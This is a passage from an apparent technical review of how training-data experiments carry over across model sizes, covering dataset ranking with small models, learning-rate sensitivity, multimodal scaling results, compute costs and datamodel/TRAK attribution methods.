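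These ten datasets differ a great deal, which probably makes them easier to rank. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested finer distinctions by training 1,050 language models on 25 datasets, with 14 model sizes and three random seeds. Many of the datasets were variants of one another, with one source removed or a different filter applied. For pairs of datasets, they counted how often the one that gave the better score with a small model also gave the higher average score across three models with a billion parameters each.

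Results from models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two datasets about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 choices were wrong. Extrapolating from curves fitted to several model sizes did no better than ranking the datasets at one size.

Some of the errors come from chance. Suppose two datasets have true scores 0.5 points apart and the standard deviation between runs is 1 point. Comparing one run on each dataset will then rank the better one first only about 64% of the time. If the true scores are 2 points apart, this rises to about 92%. Magnusson and colleagues found that predictions tended to be better on tests where scores varied little between seeds or differed widely between datasets. Even among their largest models, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 points for some datasets. A well-controlled training-data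 experiment changes one thing at a time, so it often produces the small differences that are hardest to carry over.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model with 125 million parameters on two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of repeated text. The less strict version gave better results at one learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. Both learning rates were ordinary choices, and using more seeds wouldn't fix this problem.

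They explain this with a single training step. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $g$ the gradient of the training loss, $g_v$ the gradient of the test loss, and $H$ the matrix that describes how the test loss curves. The test loss then changes by about

$$\Delta\ell \approx -\eta\, g_v\!\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g.$$

The first term is larger when the training data pushes the weights in a direction that helps on the test. The second term accounts for overshooting and grows faster as $\eta$ rises. In an invented example, $g_v \cdot g$ is 2 for dataset A and 1.5 for dataset B, and $g^\top H g$ is 30 for A and 10 for B. With $\eta = 0.02$, the loss falls by 0.034 for A and 0.028 for B, so A looks better. With $\eta = 0.08$, it falls by 0.064 for A and 0.088 for B, so B looks better.

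To see which learning rates let small models rank datasets reliably, Wang and colleagues compared 23 datasets on small and larger models, tuning each larger model's training to its dataset. The rank correlation between small and larger models was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates, and rose above 0.92 when they used rates under 0.0001.

This method is useful for choosing data but less useful for explaining abilities. At a tiny learning rate, a small model may learn too little to show the ability being studied, so researchers can rank datasets by loss but can't see whether the model combines a known shape with a known style. The largest models in this study had a billion parameters and went through their data once, while CLIP models often make many passes. For experiments on CLIP, the more useful lesson is that identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison.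 Repeating a comparison at two or three learning rates would show whether the learning rate changes which dataset does better.

### Evidence from multimodal models

Tests with multimodal models are fewer and cover smaller differences in size. *HoneyBee* (2025) reports a strong correlation between the average scores of 3- and 8-billion-parameter vision–language models across many training datasets. In *Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities* (2025), data subsets chosen with a 256-million-parameter model worked about as well for models with up to 2.2 billion parameters as subsets chosen for each model separately. Both results are encouraging, but a method for choosing useful data can succeed even if the effect of any one property of the data changes with model size.

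*20/20 Vision Language Models* allows a more direct comparison because the researchers trained models of three sizes on each of their two datasets. The table shows how many points higher the average score was with the curated data.

| Test | 1 billion parameters | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Charts | 12.3 | 11.9 | 12.6 |
| Documents | 8.7 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| General questions | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
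| Counting | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Mathematics | 1.0 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Grounding | 41.3 | 57.1 | 52.6 |

The curated data was better in every case. Its advantage on charts and documents hardly changed with model size, but its advantage on mathematics grew from 1.0 to 4.9 points. Someone who had trained only the smallest model would have chosen the right dataset but greatly underestimated its effect on mathematics in the larger one. The comparison involves only two datasets, with large differences on several tests, so it can't show how often results from small models would rank similar datasets correctly.

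Han and colleagues found another effect that depends on model size. They trained language models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters on increasing amounts of web text. On the vision-centric tests, the largest models kept improving with more text after the smaller ones had stopped. An experiment with only the small models would have suggested that adding text would bring little further improvement.

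A "larger" CLIP model can have a larger image encoder or a larger text encoder. Char and colleagues found that their largest image encoder gave the best zero-shot results when they trained on CC12M, but not when they trained on the smaller CC3M. The measured difference between those two datasets would therefore depend on which image encoder was used. When a larger text encoder lowered zero-shot scores, it didn't lower the scores of linear probes on the image features. The text encoder seems to have overfitted, adapting too closely to the training captions. Applying stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, to the text encoder removed the decline. Whether Kempf and colleagues' findings hold for a larger CLIP model might therefore depend on which encoder is larger and how it is trained.

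### Computing cost and private data

Repeating the experiments with large models and several seeds could settle these questions, but few groups have enough computing power. Han and colleagues used about 500,000 hours of GPU (graphics processor) time for more than 100 experiments. Each of their two 7-billion-parameter language models took 128 processors about 32 days, or roughly 98,000 GPU-hours. Training each model with three seeds would take about 590,000 GPU-hours, more than the whole project used. Magnusson and colleagues used about 820,000 hours on faster processors, although their largest text models had only a billion parameters.

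Cost is one obstacle to retraining many well-known models, and private training data is another. Outsiders can't retrain OpenAI's CLIP without its dog sketches because OpenAI hasn't released the training data. They can train the same architecture on LAION with and without dog sketches, which would show how the sketches affect that model. The effect on CLIP could differ, because the other images in its training data may make up for missing sketches to a different extent.

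The problem is worse for a multimodal language model whose developer discloses neither the data nor the training settings. Outsiders can still test its answers, and they can examine its activations if the developer releases the weights. But they can't reproduce the original training run, so they have no baseline to compare with a run that leaves out some of the data. They also can't tell whether an odd result comes from the data or from the random seed.

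### Predicting the effect of each training example

Most training-data experiments compare a few datasets that researchers have chosen in advance. A datamodel extends the method to individual examples. Researchers train many models on random subsets $D$ of a dataset and record some output for one test example $z$, such as the loss on a particular dog sketch. They then fit a linear function that predicts the output from the training examples in the subset:

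$$\hat f_z(D) = b + \sum_{i \in D} \tau_i.$$

The weight $\tau_i$ is the predicted change in the output from including training example $i$. Khaddaj and colleagues leave out the constant $b$, which doesn't affect how the function ranks subsets of the data.

In an invented example with three training images, $b$ is 2.0, and the weights are −0.8 for a photograph of a dog, −0.4 for a sketch of a cat and +0.1 for a photograph of a car. A negative weight means the image should lower the loss on the dog sketch. To test the datamodel, researchers train new models on subsets they didn't use to fit it.

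| Training images | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dog photograph and cat sketch | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Dog photograph and car photograph | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Cat sketch and car photograph | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual losses. Here the datamodel ranks the first subset correctly but reverses the other two, so the score is $1 - 6 \times 2/(3 \times 8) = 0.5$. In real tests, researchers use many more subsets and average the score over many test examples. A score of 1 means the datamodel ranks all the subsets correctly, and 0 means its predictions are unrelated to the results.

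Training models on random subsets quickly becomes impractical. Each training example has its own weight, so an ordinary linear fit needs at least as many trained models as examples, unless researchers assume that most weights are zero or otherwise limit them. For each dataset and test example, TRAK estimates the weights from gradients instead. It starts from a trained model with weights $\theta^*$ and treats the output as a linear function of small changes to them:

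$$f(z;\theta) \approx f(z;\theta^*) + \nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^*)\cdot(\theta-\theta^*).$$

TRAK approximates the network with a linear model and uses gradients to estimate how the output would change without a given training example. It therefore needs far fewer training runs, but its estimates are only as good as the linear approximation. Removing one image may change the network little enough for the approximation to hold, but removing every sketch may change it too much.

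Khaddaj and colleagues used TRAK on image classifiers and tested how well weights from small networks predicted the behaviour of large ones. On ImageNet, the score was 0.21 when they calculated the weights from the large network itself, and still 0.19 with networks 1,000 times smaller. The images with the most helpful or harmful weights also looked similar across sizes. Small networks therefore predicted nearly as well as large ones, but neither gave accurate predictions. Part of the error is unavoidable, because the actual losses in the test also vary with the seed.

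When the method is applied to CLIP, the output could be the similarity between a dog sketch and the caption "a sketch of a dog". But CLIP learns each pair by comparing it with the others in its batch, so the effect of one training pair may depend on which other pairs are in the data.

A linear datamodel can't represent such dependence, and compositional generalisation may involve a lot of it. Suppose the loss on a dog sketch is 2.0 if a model trains on neither dog photographs nor cat sketches, 2.0 if it trains on only one of these groups, and 0.5 if it trains on both. The best linear fit to these four cases gives each group a weight of −0.75. It predicts a loss of about 1.6 with one group alone, but the actual loss is 2.0 because neither group helps without the other.

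If a dataset contains thousands of cat sketches, almost every random half of it will contain plenty of them. A datamodel might therefore predict the results of training on random halves well and still fail badly when researchers remove every cat sketch. A high linear datamodeling score on random subsets is good evidence about other random subsets, but to support a claim about a whole category, researchers should also train models without that category and compare the results with the datamodel's prediction.

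A datamodel connects training examples directly to an output and has no terms for the features or computations in between, so even a perfect one would not describe a mechanism. If cat sketches lower the loss on a dog sketch, the network may have learned to recognise outlines or to ignore missing colour and texture, and both could produce the same datamodel weights. Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks gave the same answers after training on the same sums, so a datamodel of those answers could not distinguish the two algorithms.

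Researchers can still use the weights to decide where to look inside a network. They could search for features that respond both to the dog sketch and to the cat sketches with the most helpful weights, then disable those features to test their role.
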